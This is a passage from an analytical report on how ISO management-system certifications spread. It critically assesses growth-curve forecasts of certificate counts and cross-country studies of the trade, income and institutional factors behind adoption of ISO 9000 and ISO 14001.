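ISO 22301 sets out how an organisation should prepare for disruptions such as fires, floods and computer failures. The survey first covered it in the 2014 edition, and ISO's *Strong growth in energy and food management system standards* (2015) reported "keen interest from businesses worldwide". Ten years later it had 4,595 certificates. The largest national count was 550, so the low total reflects weak demand for certificates nearly everywhere.

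ISO 22301 stayed small even during the pandemic, which gave firms a strong reason to adopt it. Between the end of 2020 and the end of 2022, its certificates rose by 45%, but only from 2,205 to 3,200, while ISO/IEC 27001 certificates rose by 61%. Many firms surely improved their emergency plans without paying an auditor to confirm it. ISO/IEC 27001 also includes some controls on continuity, which may be enough for a customer who mainly worries about a supplier's computers.

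### EMAS and official backing

The European Union's Eco-Management and Audit Scheme (EMAS) opened to companies in 1995, a year before ISO published ISO 14001. It requires more than ISO 14001 does. Participants must prove that they comply with environmental law, publish an environmental statement checked by an outside verifier, and register with a public body, according to the European Union (2017).

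Governments have offered rewards in return. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1221/2009* (2009) encourages member states to reduce the administrative burden on registered organisations. Germany has gone further. *Indicator*, a page by the German environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), describes legal advantages for participants in areas such as energy, water and waste, and a federal target of 5,000 registered sites by 2030.

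Even so, the whole scheme had only 4,450 organisations and 20,458 sites in May 2026, according to the European Commission's *EMAS* (2026). Italy alone had 28,116 ISO 14001 certificates in 2024. The German figures show the course over two decades:

| Germany | Organisations | Sites | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1,491 | 1,958 | 961,255 |
| 2021 | 1,115 | 2,290 | 911,042 |
| 2025 | 1,228 | 5,510 | 1,436,355 |

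The middle row comes from *Text from the Indicator Report 2022* (2022) and the others from Umweltbundesamt's *Number of EMAS-registered organisations, sites and employees* (2026). Germany met its target for sites five years early but has fewer participating organisations than in 2005. The number of sites more than doubled after 2021 while organisations rose by only 10%, so a few organisations with many branches probably account for most of the increase in sites. An accurate forecast of EMAS sites could therefore have been badly wrong about the number of organisations.

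The decline began early. *What next with EMAS?*, a study of the years 1997 to 2002, found that participants benefited less from each further audit, while the cost of maintaining the system stayed the same. It concluded that even Germany could no longer sustain a large number of participants, and advised governments to stop supporting EMAS in its competition with ISO 14001. A company that mainly wanted to reassure customers could get an ISO 14001 certificate, which buyers outside Europe also recognised, without the public statement or proof of legal compliance that EMAS required.

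### What was visible at publication

These cases are most useful for testing whether early signs predict a standard's success. Official support is a weak sign, since EMAS had it and stayed small, while ISO 45001 grew large over the ILO's objections. A wide range of possible users is not enough either, because nearly any organisation could adopt the standards on bribery, business continuity or partnerships, and these stayed small.

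Having a predecessor does not reliably predict that a standard will spread widely, either. BSI had published earlier British standards on business continuity, sustainable events and business partnerships, and their ISO successors have 4,595, 154 and 110 certificates. OHSAS 18001 was different because it had certificate holders in many countries, who would lose their certified status if they did not switch to its ISO successor. The number of existing holders who must switch is probably the best early indicator of a high certificate count, but it mostly predicts the count in the first few years.

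Demand from buyers is harder to judge in advance. In its 2013 proposal, BSI argued that large companies were asking suppliers about their safety practices, and this seems to have been right. But ISO requires everyone who proposes a management standard to make a case for its market relevance, so such a case does little to show whether a standard will spread like ISO 45001 or stay small like ISO 44001. Evidence that buyers already require a certificate in their contracts would be much more useful. A legal requirement would be stronger evidence still, and energy laws may help explain the count for ISO 50001.

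Sixteen standards are too few to turn any of this into a reliable rule. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with success and eight of the sixteen happen to have it. The chance that the four largest standards all have it is about 4%. A researcher who tries twenty such features, all mutually independent, therefore has a better than even chance of finding at least one that all four share.

The largest standards are not independent cases either, because many firms combine quality, environment and safety in a single management system. China has the most quality and environment certificates, and it also has 66% of the certificates for ISO 45001, the safety standard. The success of the three standards may largely reflect factories that already had one certificate adding the other two.

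## Studies that fit growth curves to the counts

Since the early 2000s, researchers have fitted growth curves to certificate counts to predict how far the standards would spread. Podrecca and Sartor's *Forecasting the diffusion of ISO/IEC 27001* lists 21 such studies, 13 of them on ISO 9001 or ISO 14001. The curves usually match past counts closely, but most forecasts old enough to check were off by 10% to 50%.

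### The curves and their assumptions

Sixteen of the 21 studies use only the logistic curve, N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), with its ceiling K, speed r and midpoint m. An r of 0.5 means initial growth of about 65% a year. The Belgian mathematician Pierre Verhulst introduced the curve in 1838 to describe populations with limited resources. It follows from one rule about growth:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

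In the logistic curve, existing certificate holders attract new ones, but the effect weakens as fewer candidates remain. The yearly increase peaks when the number of holders reaches exactly half the ceiling. The curve assumes that certification spreads only by imitation, so with no holders at the start, no certificates would ever be issued.

The Gompertz curve also makes growth depend on existing holders, but their pull weakens much earlier:

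N(t) = K e^(−e^(−r(t − m)))

Here m is the date when the yearly increase peaks, which happens at about 37% of the ceiling. The count then takes longer to level off than in a logistic curve, so a Gompertz curve usually gives a higher ceiling when fitted to the same data. *Integrated management systems diffusion models in South European countries* (Cabecinhas, Domingues and colleagues, 2018) compared the two curves for organisations with several management systems in Italy, Portugal and Spain. The Gompertz curve worked better where the market was far from saturated, and the logistic worked better where it was closer to saturation.

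The Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, adds influence from outside:

dN/dt = (p + qN/K)(K − N)

The coefficient p measures pressure that reaches a firm regardless of how many others hold the certificate, such as a government campaign or a customer's demand. The coefficient q measures imitation. If p is zero, the model becomes the logistic with r = q. If q is zero, growth is fastest on the first day and slows from then on, so the curve is not S-shaped.

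A close fit does not prove that firms copied one another, because new contract rules that reached different industries in different years could produce the same S-shaped curve.

### Six ceilings for Europe

Franceschini, Galetto and Giannì (2004), in *A new forecasting model for the diffusion of ISO 9000 standard certifications*, fitted a logistic to six countries. They measured certificates as a percentage of each country's corporations, leaving out partnerships and sole traders. To make the curve start at zero, they shifted it down by a small amount, N₀:

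N(t) = N₀K / (N₀ + (K − N₀)e^(−rt)) − N₀

This shift turns the logistic into a Bass curve with p = rN₀/K and q = r(K − N₀)/K, though they do not describe it that way. For Italy, p is about 0.003 and q about 0.53, which would mean that outside influence accounts for only about 3% of all adoption. That is hard to reconcile with the motives they list, which include customers' demands and the conditions of public tenders.

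Italian certificates rose from 161 in 1991 to 40,000 in 2001, and the fitted curve stayed within about 0.1 percentage points of the data every year. The curve levelled off at 13% of corporations, and Franceschini and colleagues expected Italy to reach 90% of that level in 2004.

The table converts their six ceilings into certificates, using their own numbers of corporations, and compares them with the counts for 2005.

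| Country | Last count in the fit | Fitted ceiling (95% interval) | Count in 2005 | Error of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 40,000 | 65,400 (63,400–67,500) | 98,028 | −33% |
| Britain | 63,725 | 62,200 (59,100–65,300) | c. 46,000 | +35% |
| Netherlands | 11,036 | 11,200 (10,700–11,700) | c. 9,100 | +23% |
| Germany | 32,500 | 35,800 (32,400–39,200) | 39,816 | −10% |
| Spain | 15,568 | 24,000 (20,900–27,100) | c. 48,000 | −50% |
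| France | 17,170 | 19,000 (17,500–20,500) | c. 25,000 | −24% |

The counts marked "c." are estimated from the certificates per 1,000 inhabitants that Sampaio, Saraiva and Rodrigues report in *ISO 9001 certification forecasting models*.

By 2005, the counts in four countries had passed their ceilings. Those in Britain and the Netherlands had dropped well below theirs, although a logistic growth curve never falls. None of the six counts lies inside its interval, though Germany's missed by less than 2%. The intervals were so narrow because they were based only on how far past counts scattered around the curve. They did not allow for the curve being wrong or for something disturbing it. In an appendix, Franceschini and colleagues state that they assume no outside event, such as a change in regulation, interferes with growth. One such event, the deadline for moving to the 2000 version of ISO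 9001, came a few weeks before their article's publication date.

Part of the Italian error comes from growth in the number of corporations, which had been about 5% a year. If that continued, 13% of corporations would have meant roughly 81,000 certificates in 2005, still well short of 98,028. Sampaio and colleagues make the error look larger than it was by comparing the 13% ceiling with a finding that 42% of Italian companies held certificates in 2005. But 98,028 is 42% of only about 233,000 companies, fewer than half the corporations Italy had in 2000, so the two percentages must be based on different definitions of a company.

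Franceschini and colleagues also suggested that a ceiling near 10% of corporations might be "a kind of native property of the certification process". Their own estimates ranged from 2% in France to 13% in Italy, so the generalisation was already doubtful. Two years later, *A worldwide analysis of ISO 9000 standard diffusion* (Franceschini, Galetto and Cecconi, 2006) reported a "saturation effect" in each country. But Italy reached 130,066 certificates in 2009, twice its fitted ceiling, and in 2024 Italy, Germany and Spain were still above their fitted ceilings.

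### Expanding, mature and declining countries

Marimon Viadiu, Casadesús Fa and Heras Saizarbitoria (2006), in *ISO 9000 and ISO 14000 standards*, applied the same logistic method to worldwide counts for the environmental standard. They found that it had spread in a very similar way to the quality standard, over time and across industries. Casadesús, Marimon Viadiu and Heras (2008), in *ISO 14001 diffusion*, then described three national patterns. Expanding countries are gaining certificates for both standards, mature countries are losing quality certificates but still gaining environmental ones, and declining countries are losing both.

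These labels describe a country's recent past and are poor predictors. Using data for 2002 to 2007, the researchers had classed China, Italy, Japan and Spain as expanding. Prestanicola, Galetto and Marimon (2016) checked those labels against data up to 2013 in *The evolution of intensity certification in ISO 9001 and ISO14001*, measuring certificates relative to national income. China and Italy had continued to expand, but Japan and Spain were declining.

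Prestanicola and colleagues also reproduce the figures on withdrawn certificates that ISO released for 2006 to 2011. In 2009 China had 30,669 ISO 9001 withdrawals, or 12% of the certificates valid at the end of that year, even though its total was growing fast. Spain's withdrawals rose from 5,170 to 13,504 in the same year. A logistic curve fitted to valid certificates reflects only the net change, which is new certificates minus withdrawals. A country where few firms join and few leave can therefore have the same curve as one with high turnover, but the second country's count would fall much faster if new applications stopped.

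Researchers had to revise their models once certificate counts began to fall. Marimon, Heras and Casadesus (2009), in *ISO 9000 and ISO 14000 standards*, noted that earlier models had used no data from countries that were clearly losing certificates, and discussed how to project a decline. Mastrogiacomo, Carrozza and colleagues (2021), in *Is 'post-decline' the next phase of the diffusion of ISO 9001 certifications?*, used European data from 1993 to 2017 and added another phase, in which the count stabilises because the incentives to join and to leave balance. But a theory that is given a new phase whenever the data depart from it can describe almost any history, and gives little guidance on what comes next.

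National curves also hide differences between industries. In *Diffusion of ISO 9000 and ISO 14000 certification in Italian commodity sectors*, Franceschini, Galetto and colleagues (2008) counted certified sites in each Italian industry and compared them with the industry's share of the economy. Industries reacted differently to the version change of 2003. A single smooth curve for Italy averages over these reactions and would make the effect of a one-off deadline look like normal growth.

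### Forecasts of the world total

The two main forecasts of ISO 9001 certificates worldwide had no ceiling. Saraiva and Duarte, whose 2003 forecasts Sampaio and colleagues reproduce, extended a parabola, so the yearly increase itself grows by about 7,400 certificates each year. Sampaio and colleagues used exponential smoothing, which estimates the current level and trend, giving most weight to recent years. It then extends them in a straight line, which in their forecast rises by 118,750 certificates a year.

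| Forecast by | Year | Forecast | Later count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saraiva and Duarte | 2002 | 589,843 | c. 562,000 | +5% |
| | 2003 | 686,272 | 497,919 | +38% |
| | 2004 | 790,071 | 660,132 | +20% |
| | 2005 | 901,240 | 773,867 | +16% |
| | 2006 | 1,019,778 | 896,929 | +14% |
| Sampaio and colleagues | 2007 | 1,016,094 | 951,486 | +7% |
| | 2008 | 1,134,844 | 982,832 | +15% |
| | 2009 | 1,253,594 | 1,064,785 | +18% |

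All eight forecasts were too high. The largest error, for 2003, comes mostly from ISO's removal of certificates to the old versions, which no growth curve could have predicted. Sampaio and colleagues forecast 1,372,344 certificates for 2010. The count was 1,101,272 in 2012, according to *ISO 9001 certification and failure risk*, and ISO did not report a total above the forecast until its 2024 edition.

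Sampaio and colleagues gave wide intervals that were more useful than their central figures. The 2007 and 2009 counts fell inside the intervals, and the 2008 count was below the lower limit by less than half a per cent.

Their comparison of the two models is less fair. They report an average error of 10.2% for Saraiva and Duarte's model and 9.7% for their own. But the 9.7% covers only the years they used to fit their model, while the 10.2% includes five years of real forecasts.

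Sampaio and colleagues also tried to predict certificates per inhabitant in each country from the previous year's figure and, for some groups, national income. This time they tested the models on countries left out of the fit, and the results were poor. For the 49 countries with slower growth, the model explained 86% of the variation between countries when fitted to all of them, but the equivalent figure for omitted countries was 16%. For the nine fast-growing countries, it dropped from 74% to 9%. They nevertheless call the models' forecasting abilities "reasonable".

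### A grey-model forecast for information security

Podrecca and Sartor made the first such forecast for ISO/IEC 27001. They used grey models, a family of methods that the Chinese scholar Julong Deng introduced in the 1980s for short and noisy series. The basic version replaces the yearly counts with their running total, which smooths out the noise, then fits an exponential curve to that total and converts the result back into yearly figures. The version they preferred adds two adjustable parameters, which they chose to minimize the error.

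They fitted the model to the years 2010 to 2020 in six countries and projected it to 2030. The average error ranged from 4% for Britain to 15% for China, on a scale where anything under 10% counts as a "highly accurate forecast". But this error again covers only the years used to fit the model.

| Country | 2020 figure in the study | Forecast for 2024 | Certificates in 2024 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
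| China | 12,489 | 49,380 | 33,359 | 412,338 |
| Japan | 18,103 | 27,038 | at most 6,758 | 59,704 |
| Britain | 5,897 | 11,528 | at most 6,758 | 29,465 |
| India | 5,449 | 10,367 | at most 6,758 | 26,509 |
| Germany | 3,367 | 9,035 | at most 6,758 | 40,752 |
| Italy | 3,324 | 8,400 | at most 6,758 | 35,708 |

The 2024 counts come from GlobalSTD, which lists no more than 6,758 for any country except China. Compared with these counts, all six forecasts were too high. The forecast for China was 48% too high, and the one for Japan was at least four times the count.

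However, the study almost certainly mixes certificates with sites. Its 2020 figures for these six countries add up to 48,629, while ISO counted only 44,486 certificates worldwide that year. Its figures for Japan nearly double between 2017 and 2020. The register of Japan's accreditation body, ISMS-AC (2026), which covers only certificates issued under its own accreditation, grew by about 16% over roughly the same period. Much of the growth that the model extended to 2030 probably came from a change in the unit counted.

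The study did much better as a forecast of sites. Podrecca and Sartor put the world total for 2020 at 85,000, of which the six countries had 57%. The same share of the 179,877 sites in 2024 would be about 103,000, and their six forecasts add up to 115,748, only 12% more. The forecast for 2030 is still hard to believe, because it gives China alone more than twice as many sites as the whole world had in 2024. The model has no ceiling, so it extends Chinese growth of about 42% a year indefinitely and would put China at about 14 million sites by 2040.

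### A ceiling for Japan

Japan's register allows a cleaner test because it covers a single accreditation scheme from its start in 2002. The digital-economy institute JIPDEC ran the scheme until 2018, when ISMS-AC split off as a separate body. The register shows 144 certified organisations in March 2003, 2,168 in March 2007 and 3,783 in March 2011. These three equally spaced counts are enough to calculate a logistic ceiling by hand.

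On a logistic curve, the quantity 1/N − 1/K shrinks by the same factor in every interval of equal length. Call the three counts P0, P1 and P2. The shrinkage from P0 to P1 must equal the shrinkage from P1 to P2, and solving for K gives:

K = P1(P0P1 + P1P2 − 2P0P2) / (P1² − P0P2)

The bracket in the numerator is 312,192 + 8,201,544 − 1,089,504 = 7,424,232. The denominator is 4,700,224 − 544,752 = 4,155,472. Dividing the first by the second and multiplying by 2,168 gives a ceiling of about 3,870.

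The next year's count was 4,030, and the latest, for March 2026, is 8,470, more than double the estimated maximum. Using more data would not have helped, since a least-squares fit to all nine year-end counts gives a ceiling of about 3,800. A Gompertz curve through the same three points gives about 4,370, which the count passed in March 2014.

The result does not depend on the choice of 2011. The next table repeats the calculation with later data, always starting from the 144 organisations counted in March 2003.

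| Data up to | Middle count | Last count | Logistic ceiling | First count above the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2007 | 852 | 2,168 | 2,770 | 3,176 (March 2009) |
| March 2011 | 2,168 | 3,783 | 3,870 | 4,030 (March 2012) |
| March 2015 | 3,176 | 4,620 | 4,650 | 4,827 (March 2016) |
| March 2021 | 4,030 | 6,374 | 6,430 | 6,807 (March 2022) |
| March 2025 | 4,492 | 8,052 | 8,150 | 8,470 (March 2026) |

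In the last four rows, the ceiling is no more than 3% above the latest count, and the register's count passed it within a year. Japanese growth slowed after 2009, as the curve requires, but then settled at a few hundred organisations a year and later picked up again. The largest increases since 2009 came in the years to March 2022, 2023 and 2024. A logistic curve speeds up only once, so when it is fitted to the counts, the first long slowdown is taken as the approach to the ceiling.

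### Why early counts hardly constrain the ceiling

Fitting a logistic curve can mislead a forecaster both before and after growth slows. While growth is still close to exponential, almost any ceiling fits the data. When adoption is at 2% of the ceiling, the logistic rule lowers a growth rate of 50% a year only to 49%, a difference too small to detect in certificate counts. Once growth slows for any reason, even a recession or a few certification bodies failing to report, the fitted curve levels off and gives a precise ceiling that is often far too low.

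Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, examined this problem with real and simulated data, mainly for the Bass model. They found that the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of adopters in the last period of data. As later periods are added, the ceiling tends to rise and the estimate of imitation tends to fall. They attributed the bias to data that contain too little information for the number of parameters. The Japanese ceilings behave this way, and four of the six European ones are within 11% of the last count in the fit. Growth had ended in Britain and the Netherlands but not in Germany and France, and the fitted curves could not be used to tell the two pairs apart.

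### Where the curves are still useful

Growth curves work well for comparing adoption histories once most of the growth is over. They reduce a long series to a speed (r) and a midpoint, so a researcher can check, for example, whether Dutch firms adopted ISO 9001 faster than Italian ones (they did, with an r of 0.88 against 0.53). A fitted curve also makes sudden departures easy to spot, such as the break of 2003, but explaining them requires other sources.

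Errors in forecasts a year or two ahead are often tolerable, but simpler methods may do as well. The logistic curve fitted to the Japanese counts in March 2011 predicts 3,835 organisations a year later, 5% too few. Adding the previous year's increase to the latest count predicts 4,101, 2% too many. Anyone who publishes a curve should show that it beats this simpler method on years not used to fit it, and none of the forecasts above came with such a test.

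The speeds in this literature also come from a biased sample, because researchers have mostly chosen standards that spread widely. *Social Accountability 8000 standard certification* is one exception, applying the logistic curve to a labour standard in 65 countries. But Podrecca and Sartor's list contains no study of the ISO standards on bribery, business continuity or road safety.

For a new standard, it is safest to take the ceiling from elsewhere, such as the range that comparable standards have reached, and use the curve to work out what follows from it. The ISO Survey has published only one yearly count for ISO/IEC 42001, which is not enough to estimate the three parameters of a logistic curve. Even with three counts, the curve would usually pass through every point exactly whether or not the ceiling was right, so the fit would be no evidence for the ceiling.

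## Cross-country studies of what drove adoption

In 2001 Sweden had 233 ISO 14001 certificates per million inhabitants, Germany 41, the United States 6 and China fewer than one, as Neumayer and Perkins report in *What explains the uneven take-up of ISO 14001 at the global level* (2004). A growth curve can describe each country's record but cannot explain these differences, so researchers compare many countries and look for features associated with high counts. They have fairly good evidence that certificates spread along trade and foreign investment ties, but much weaker evidence that those ties caused the spread.

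### One design and three routes of influence

Most of these researchers use a panel, a table with one row for each country in each year. Neumayer and Perkins (2005), in *Uneven geographies of organizational practice*, for example, studied ISO 9000 in 130 countries from 1995 to 2001, which gives up to 910 rows. A regression then estimates how the number of certificates changes with one feature of a country while the others stay the same. In simplified form:

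ln C(i, t) = a + b₁T + b₂Y + b₃F + b₄G + b₅ ln C(i, t − 1) + error

Here C(i, t) is the number of certificates in country i in year t. T measures the country's trade ties, Y its income per head, F foreign investment and G the role of government. The last term before the error is the country's certificate count a year earlier. If a feature is also in logarithms, its coefficient is an elasticity. For example, a coefficient of 0.7 on income means that 1% more income goes with about 0.7% more certificates. Few researchers include all of these terms.

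The explanations mostly come from a theory of why organisations grow alike, which the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell published in 1983. They distinguished three routes:

- **Coercive:** a firm gives in to a partner it depends on, such as a government or a large customer.
- **Mimetic:** a firm copies its peers, either because it is unsure what works or because it fears losing business to them.
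- **Normative:** engineers and managers with similar training come to see a practice as the proper way to work.

The routes overlap in practice. If a Thai parts maker gets a certificate soon after its Japanese customer, the customer may have demanded it, the Thai managers may have copied it, or the engineers in both firms may have learned from the same textbooks. A country's yearly count of certificates would be the same in all three cases.

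### Trading partners and foreign investors

*Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (Guler, Guillén and Macpherson, 2002) tested the theory on ISO 9000 in 85 countries from 1993 to 1998. The first of its two trade measures covers a country's direct ties to countries with certificates. It is the sum, over all trading partners, of each partner's certificates multiplied by the square of that partner's share of the country's trade. Squaring gives the main partners far more weight. Britain had 58,963 certificates in 1998, so a country that did half its trade with Britain would score about 14,700 from that link, and a country that did a tenth would score about 590.

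The second measure compares what countries trade across 34 product groups, regardless of whom they trade with. Two countries that both export cars and import oil compete in the same markets, so their firms have a reason to match each other's certificates.

Both measures were associated with more certificates, but the elasticity was much larger for direct ties (0.72) than for the other measure (0.15). The elasticity was 0.37 for the stock of foreign investment in the country and 0.46 for government consumption, a proxy for the state's power as a buyer. To test the normative route, Guler and colleagues counted articles on quality and production by each country's researchers. They found no significant effect in their main model, but found one in two of their three alternative versions. Journal articles are a rough measure of what factory engineers believe, so the main model's result is weak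 evidence against the normative route.

The findings on direct trade ties and foreign investment are the most reliable of these. When Guler and colleagues switched to ordinary least squares, the standard regression method, the effects of government and similar trade were no longer significant.

Even the result for direct ties has a weakness. The model with only basic controls leaves certificate growth of about 59% a year unexplained, and the full model reduces this to about 7%. Guler and colleagues conclude that certification spread through trade networks. But a country's trade score rises whenever its partners gain certificates, and almost all countries were gaining them in the 1990s. The score may therefore have absorbed a worldwide rise that had other causes. Guler and colleagues included only a straight-line time trend, whereas a separate term for each year would have removed much of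 this common growth.

The early counts are also unevenly spaced. The first four date from January 1993, September 1993, June 1994 and December 1995, so the first three "years" of growth lasted eight, nine and eighteen months.

The measure is also limited for forecasting because it explains one country's certificates by those of other countries. It can help predict which country will adopt next, but not the world total. The data begin six years after ISO published the standard, and Guler and colleagues warn that other factors may have driven adoption in those early years, the stage ISO/IEC 42001 is in now.

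### Does one standard prepare the way for the next?

Charles Corbett and David Kirsch published the first regression study of ISO 14000, the environmental series that includes ISO 14001, in 2001. They asked professionals around the world what might explain national differences, then tested their answers against 1998 certificate counts from 63 countries. Higher exports and more ratified environmental treaties were both associated with more certificates. The strongest predictor was a country's number of ISO 9000 certificates. Income per head had no significant effect.

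Vastag (2004), in *Revisiting ISO 14000 diffusion*, re-examined the question with a regression tree, which splits the countries into two groups at the cut-off that best separates high counts from low ones, then splits those groups again. The tree explained 73% of the variation with only two variables, ISO 9000 certificates and environmental treaties. Corbett and Kirsch replied that this confirmed their main findings, but objected that the tree's four groups of countries had no evident rationale and that many other groupings were possible.

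Zaher and Setyaningsih (2024), in *ISO 14000 as a driver of sustainability*, repeated the analysis with 2022 data for the same 63 countries. ISO 9000 certificates were again the first and most important split, and the tree explained 83% of the variation. Exports no longer played a part. Without ISO 9000, the tree used treaties, income and industry's share of the economy, and explained 64%. These figures overstate how well the method works, because the cut-offs are chosen to fit the data and the final groups could contain as few as five countries. A test on countries outside the sample would have been more convincing.

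Part of the link between the two standards in 2022 also comes from how the numbers were produced. Zaher and Setyaningsih divided both counts by national income, so an error in a country's income figure moves both densities in the same direction. Both counts also come from the ISO Survey, so a certification body that fails to report usually lowers both.

Neumayer and Perkins found that the ISO 9000 count had no significant effect once they included the previous year's ISO 14001 count. This does not settle the matter either, since any past help from ISO 9000 would already show up in the previous year's ISO 14001 count. Delmas and Montes Sancho (2011) followed ISO 14001 over eleven years and found that ISO 9000 mattered throughout. Delmas and Montiel (2008), who studied the chemical industry in 113 countries, raise the possibility that an earlier standard could also hamper a later one. A firm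 that has one certificate may feel that it doesn't need another.

### Income, export markets and the state

Corbett and Kirsch included only countries with at least one ISO 14000 certificate, which left out many poor countries and may be why income seemed not to matter. Neumayer and Perkins covered 142 countries from 1996 to 2001, including countries without certificates, and found that income had the strongest influence on adoption.

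The table shows how the number of certificates changes when a feature rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the values are. Neumayer and Perkins report the ISO 14001 figures directly. The ISO 9000 figures are calculated from the coefficients and standard deviations that Guler and colleagues report.

| Feature | ISO 9000, 85 countries | ISO 14001, 142 countries |
|---|---|---|
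| Income per head | +191% | +74% |
| Certificates of direct trading partners | +128% | – |
| Foreign investment in the country | +51% | +18% |
| Certificates of countries with similar trade | +14% | – |
| Exports to the European Union | – | +31% |
| Exports to Japan | – | +20% |
| Exports to the United States | – | −26% |
| Environmental groups per head | – | +18% |
| Role of government | +18% | −15% |

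The columns are not directly comparable because the ISO 14001 figures cover only the immediate effect. In that model, each year's count depends partly on the previous year's, so the long-run effects are much larger.

Some of the ISO 14001 figures also depend on data that cannot be right. One standard deviation of exports to the EU is 57% of a country's GDP, and the highest value is 664%. A more realistic increase of ten percentage points is associated with only about 5% more certificates. Neumayer and Perkins report that countries with lower output per worker had more certificates, and suggest that inefficient firms can find more cheap savings. But the highest output per worker in their data is more than 10,000 times the lowest, while for income per head the ratio is about 100.

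Countries without certificates cause a different problem, because zero has no logarithm. A small positive number has to replace it, and the lowest value in the data is equivalent to 0.001 certificates per million people. Going from none to one per million then counts as a thousandfold increase, the same as going from one to 1,000. The results therefore largely reflect where the first certificates appeared, and are less informative about how countries reached high numbers.

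The opposite signs for government are hard to reconcile because the two measures overlap. Guler and colleagues used government consumption, which is one component of the index of state intervention that Neumayer and Perkins took from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Perhaps the state promotes quality certificates as a customer, while environmental certificates appeal most where it regulates less. Berliner and Prakash's *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance* offers some support for the second idea. Prakash and Matthew Potoski had earlier argued that ISO 14001 spreads through exports to markets where many firms already hold it, so where a country exports matters more than how much. A buyer who trusts a country's environmental inspectors has less need of a certificate, and Berliner and Prakash, who studied 129 countries from 1997 to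 2009, found that the pull of foreign customers and investors depended on weak regulation at home.

The other odd result is the negative sign on exports to the United States, which Neumayer and Perkins admit they cannot explain. They had expected no effect, because few American companies required ISO 14001 from their suppliers.

Magali Delmas's 2002 work, as summarised by Neumayer and Perkins, attributed the low American numbers to differences in institutions. BSI promoted the standard in Britain, but the United States had no equivalent body. German regulators often relaxed their demands on certified firms, while the more legalistic American system made such concessions difficult. Many European firms also had experience with EMAS or similar schemes, which lowered the cost of adding ISO 14001. These explanations are plausible, but there are too few countries to tell which mattered most.

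Delmas and Montes Sancho found that governments and civil society influenced the adoption of ISO 14001 mainly in its early years and less later, while trade mattered throughout. If the same holds for ISO/IEC 42001, adoption in its first few years will be a poor guide to which countries eventually adopt it most.

### Neighbours, trading partners and similar cultures

A country's main trading partners are often its neighbours, and neighbours often share a language or legal tradition. A study that measures only trade may therefore attribute the effects of proximity and cultural similarity to trade. In *A Spatiotemporal Analysis of the Global Diffusion of ISO 9000*, Albuquerque, Bronnenberg and Corbett (2007) tried to separate these effects using nine years of data for 56 countries.

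They defined several alternative networks between countries and compared how well each one accounted for the spread of certificates. One can write the idea as an extension of the Bass curve:

dNᵢ/dt = (p + qNᵢ/Kᵢ + c Σⱼ wᵢⱼNⱼ/Kⱼ)(Kᵢ − Nᵢ)

Nᵢ is the number of certificates in country i and Kᵢ is its ceiling. The coefficients p and q measure outside influence and imitation at home, as before. The new term adds up adoption in every other country j, weighted by how close j is to i (wᵢⱼ), and c measures how strongly this foreign adoption spills over. Closeness means physical proximity in a geographic network, the amount two countries trade in a trade network, and cultural similarity in a cultural network.

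Only pairs of countries that are close in one network and distant in another help show which network fits better. In the 1990s Australia traded more with Japan than with Britain, but was culturally much closer to Britain. If Australian certificates tended to rise after Japanese ones, the trade network would fit better, and if they tended to rise after British ones, the cultural network would. France and Belgium are close on almost any measure, so they do very little to distinguish the networks. With 56 countries, the result depends on a limited number of informative pairs.

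Albuquerque and colleagues used Bayesian methods to compare versions of their model by how probable each made the observed counts. Including influence between countries improved both fit and predictive accuracy. Geography was a main channel of influence for both standards, along with bilateral trade for ISO 9000 and cultural similarity for ISO 14000.

The difference may arise because foreign buyers care more about whether a supplier's parts are reliable than about how it treats its local river. They therefore have more reason to ask for ISO 9000 than for ISO 14001, and managers deciding on ISO 14001 may look instead to countries with similar public attitudes. This would also fit the weak result for exports in the 2022 data. Neumayer and Perkins found that exports to Europe and Japan were associated with more ISO 14001 certificates, which is evidence against this explanation, but weak evidence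 because their export data contain errors.

The division was probably less clear at the start. For September 1993, Guler and colleagues report 2,695 ISO 9000 certificates in Australia, 1,007 in South Africa, 523 in Singapore and 489 in New Zealand. Together, these four former British territories had more than twice as many as Germany and Japan combined. Language and old institutional ties, or BSI's efforts to sell certification abroad, seem to have mattered for ISO 9000 before trade became the main channel.

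Albuquerque and colleagues also found that diffusion was faster in countries that adopted later, and faster for ISO 14000 than for ISO 9000. A standard can spread quickly towards a low ceiling, so this finding is compatible with ISO 14001 having far fewer certificates at ten years than ISO 9001. The estimated speed for ISO 14000 may also be too high, because its record was shorter, and Van den Bulte and Lilien found that short records make imitation look stronger than it is.

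### What certification costs and who can audit

Trade and culture may give a firm a reason to want a certificate, but the firm also has to be able to pay for one and find an auditor. The World Bank's *Leveraging Standards for Development Outcomes*, part of its *World Development Report 2025*, draws on surveys of individual firms and reports that the share with an internationally recognised certificate rises with a country's income and the quality of its testing and accreditation bodies. Certificates are also more common among exporters and large firms.

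This seems to conflict with Zaher and Setyaningsih, who found more ISO 14000 certificates per dollar of GDP in countries with lower incomes. Most of the conflict could come from the different denominators, since the World Bank measured the share of firms and Neumayer and Perkins measured certificates per person. If one country is twice as rich per head as another and has 50% more certificates per person, it has 25% fewer per dollar. In any case, the simple correlation between income and certificates per dollar was almost exactly zero in the 2022 data.

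The cost figures need careful reading. Among its main messages, the World Bank states that certification can cost up to $425,000 per firm in developing countries. The chapter itself traces this number to a study of what exporters spend on average to meet technical regulations in foreign markets, which can mean redesigning a product. The quoted prices for ISO 14001 are far lower:

| Country | Quoted cost of ISO 14001 certification |
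|---|---|
| Germany | about $3,000 for small companies, up to $11,500 for larger ones |
| United States | $5,000 to $8,000 for firms with fewer than ten staff |
| Ethiopia | $700 to $5,000, including implementation |
| Vietnam | $1,035 to $1,862, usually including consulting |

Many of these prices come from companies that sell certification or advice, and they leave out much of the staff time. Guler and colleagues cite an average of $187,000 for ISO 9000 in 1996, ranging from $50,000 to several million depending on the size and complexity of production. A firm that already keeps good records may pay little beyond the auditor's fee, while one that has to reorganise its factory will pay many times that. Consulting, new equipment and logistics make up a larger share of the total in poor countries, and firms without a local laboratory have to send samples abroad for testing. These costs are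 largely fixed, so they burden small firms most.

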